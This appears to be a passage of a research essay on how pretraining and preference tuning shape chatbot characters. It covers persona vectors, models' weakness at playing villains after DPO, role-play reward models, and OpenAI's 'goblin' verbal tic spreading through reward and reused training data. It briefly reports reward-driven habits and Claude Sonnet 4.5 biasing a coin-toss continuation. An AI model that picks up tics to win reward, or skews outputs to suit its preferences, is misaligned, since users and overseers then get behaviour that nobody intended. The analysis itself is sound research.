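*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) tested whether character traits exist before tuning, using copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at many points in its pretraining. The researchers had each copy write as a cruel character and as a harmless one, then subtracted its average internal activity when writing as the harmless character from its average when writing as the cruel one. Adding this difference to a model's internal activity as it writes should make its answers crueller. The researchers did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

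The method began to work after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions taken from those early versions of the model still changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot. Post-training therefore reused traits that the base model already had. The directions for cruelty and sycophancy lost much of their effect at the DPO stage, while the one for rudeness had already weakened when the model was trained to imitate example answers. But the study measured single traits, and a model could represent cruelty without containing a set of complete characters.

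None of this evidence shows that raters' ideas of a role determine which character a model ends up playing. A stereotyped character could also come directly from the base model. According to *alignment fine tuning is character writing*, a base model given only a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes. The essay reports that a model couldn't play an invented character well from a short description, but played her very well when also given the full story she came from.

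### How well chatbots play villains

If tuning favours kind and honest characters, chatbots should be worse at playing cruel and dishonest ones. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with 800 characters from 325 scenes in books, choosing 200 from each of four moral levels that Gemini 2.5 Pro had assigned. They told each chatbot that it was an expert actor, gave it the character's profile and the scene, and had it continue the story.

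A language model then listed every lapse from the character's personality and graded each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of these grades, $D_m$ is the worst single grade, and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. These are the averages across all the chatbots:

| Level | Kind of character | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragon, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
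| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoist, who puts their own interests first | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villain, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

The score falls at every level, but most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. This is a little surprising if the cause is training against harmful content, because egoists, unlike villains, often don't set out to hurt people. The chatbots may find it harder to drop the assistant's considerate manner than to portray harm.

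The bonus for speaking four extra turns is 0.6 points, slightly more than the whole gap between paragons and villains, so the comparison is fair only if characters at each level speak about equally often.

Yi and colleagues also calculated an average penalty for each personality trait. Negative traits had a higher penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16). Among villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the highest penalties. The researchers argue that these traits conflict most directly with training to be honest and helpful. But the chatbots also had difficulty with loyalty, a positive trait, which this explanation doesn't cover. Loyal paragons had a penalty of 3.43 and loyal villains 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains.

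The most interesting failure was replacing manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original, she changes shape and tries to seduce him. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with the highest villain score, wrote a battle of wits with calculated smiles and subtle provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens to send her back "in pieces".

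The judge found one lapse of severity 4 in GLM's Maeve, and two in Claude's, of severity 5 and 3. If Maeve spoke six times in each version, GLM's would score 3.5 and Claude's 1.4. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than ordinary aggression, but in this scene Claude may have been avoiding seduction instead. A shouting villain is also a stock figure, but the study can't show whether such portrayals are caricatures because it didn't measure exaggeration as CoMPosT does.

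### Does safety tuning cause the problem?

*Too Good to be Bad* can't answer this, because it tested only finished chatbots. Yi and colleagues point out that Claude models, which are known for strong safety training, ranked much lower for playing villains than for general conversation. But Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest villain scores, and a company's reputation for safety is a poor measure of how it trained a particular model. The judge was also a language model, so its scores may reflect fixed assumptions about villains.

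Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the cause in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters, about half from films and series and the rest invented. GPT-4o classified 106 as moral and 105 as immoral. All five open models tested were worse at playing the immoral characters, whether or not the characters were already famous.

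The researchers also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality. Making moral characters immoral lowered the score of one large Qwen model by 22.2 points, but making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. Rewriting may lower scores in both cases by making the profiles less coherent. If this effect is the same size in both directions, the change in morality accounts for about 13 points and the rewriting for about 9.

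Their most useful test compared one model before and after DPO. Three characters acted out a scene together, and GPT-4o judged the result. A scene counted as immoral if at least two of the three characters were:

| Measure | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, before DPO | 19.7 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| Overall, after DPO | 25.4 | 17.8 | 7.6 |
| Fidelity to character, before DPO | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
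| Fidelity to character, after DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

DPO nearly halved the model's fidelity to character in immoral scenes and slightly improved it in moral ones. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that the direction for cruelty loses much of its effect at the same stage. Preference tuning therefore seems to make villains less convincing, although more than half of the overall gap existed before that tuning.

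This still doesn't mean that raters disliked the villains, since they may never have seen any. If raters only judge how an assistant answers requests, they will reasonably reject deceit and cruelty, and tuning may carry that preference over into fiction. The mistake would then be applying sound judgements about an assistant to fictional characters.

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that general reward models are poor judges of role-play. Three annotators with at least a Master's degree in language processing compared pairs of replies written in character. Seventeen openly available reward models agreed with the annotators' choices between 47% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

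The researchers then trained their own reward model on rankings of role-play replies, and it agreed 88% of the time. The people who made those rankings followed guidelines to favour natural, vivid replies that were faithful to the character, and to mark down emotionally flat ones. The instruction to favour vividness could itself encourage exaggeration, whatever the raters think a villain is like.

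### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

A company can also reward a character on purpose and get an unwanted habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The published part of this personality's instructions described an enthusiastic, playful mentor but did not mention creatures.

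The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. A single goblin metaphor can be a good joke, so identifying a tic takes many examples and a comparison with similar writing. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

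To find the cause, OpenAI took answers from its reinforcement learning runs and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the preference, but at a low β even a small preference can have a big effect.

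The comparison also doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would show whether the word itself made a difference. Typicality bias is a less likely cause, since goblin metaphors are an unusual way to explain something.

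### The feedback loop

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they would also roughly triple in other answers, from 0.01% to 0.03%. Mentions could therefore increase in other answers and still be far more common in Nerdy ones.

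The same network produces every personality, so training one can change the rest. Marks and colleagues give an example of a preference spreading beyond the assistant's own answers. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the assistant got a harmless dice problem or a request to help poison a city's water. They stopped before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the message. It wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, its base model typically gave each outcome about an even chance.

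The other reason is that developers reuse models' answers as training examples. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Some of those answers then become training examples, which makes the tic even more likely.

Suppose that goblins first appear in 0.1% of answers and that each round of reinforcement learning triples their odds. If every round started from the same model, they would appear in 0.3% of answers after each round. But if each round starts from a model trained to imitate the previous round's answers, their share rises to 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.6% and then 7.5%.

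Removing the reward stops this growth but leaves the mentions of goblins already in the examples. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, deleted the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its imitation examples contained many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 used these words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

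OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came from the shared network and how much from the reused examples. It also doesn't report whether other Nerdy traits, such as enthusiasm for science and jokes about pretension, spread along with the creature words. Those traits should have become more common too if training had selected a whole character. If only the creature words spread, the model probably learned a habit of vocabulary.

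OpenAI also doesn't say whether people or a language model produced the Nerdy reward. **The case shows how a judge's idea of a character can turn into a verbal tic, but it doesn't show that crowd raters caused the tic.** If the judge was a language model, its preference for goblins may have come from its own training. If people supplied the ratings, the reward model may still have exaggerated a slight preference, as reward models did with jargon.

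### How to test raters directly

A direct test would have different groups, such as people who call themselves nerds and a random sample of the public, judge the same pairs of answers. The two answers in a pair would differ in only one feature, such as whether a nerdy teacher's explanation mentions a goblin or whether a villain's threat is veiled or open. Before seeing any answers, each person would describe how the character should behave, so that researchers could check whether people reward what they described.

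The researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, with one judgement from each person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that chooses goblins 50% of the time and one that chooses them 60% of the time. Everyone should get the same instructions. In a separate comparison, the researchers could then measure how much the instructions matter by asking some people to choose the more vivid answer and others to choose the better one.

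The researchers would next train a reward model on each group's choices and use it to tune copies of the same language model with the same β. They would need to repeat this several times per group, because chance alone can produce very different characters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small Qwen model chose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and each used one of two questions to ask for the reward. They produced different characters, including a Party loyalist and one that claimed to have human-like feelings. Fixed human ratings should give steadier results than a model that grades itself, but with only one run per group, the researchers could still mistake chance for the raters' influence. They could also train a set of models on choices made by coin toss,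 to see what the procedure does without any real preferences.

Measuring the habit at each stage would then show where it came from. If a slight majority of raters choose the answer with the goblin, the reward model predicts the same share, and the tuned model mentions goblins far more often than that, then the raters' preference started the habit and the low β caused most of the increase. If raters split evenly but the reward model scores goblin answers higher, the habit came from the reward model or the language model it was built on. Testing the tuned models without the nerdy instructions would show whether one group's idea of a character also affects the answers given to people who never asked for that character.
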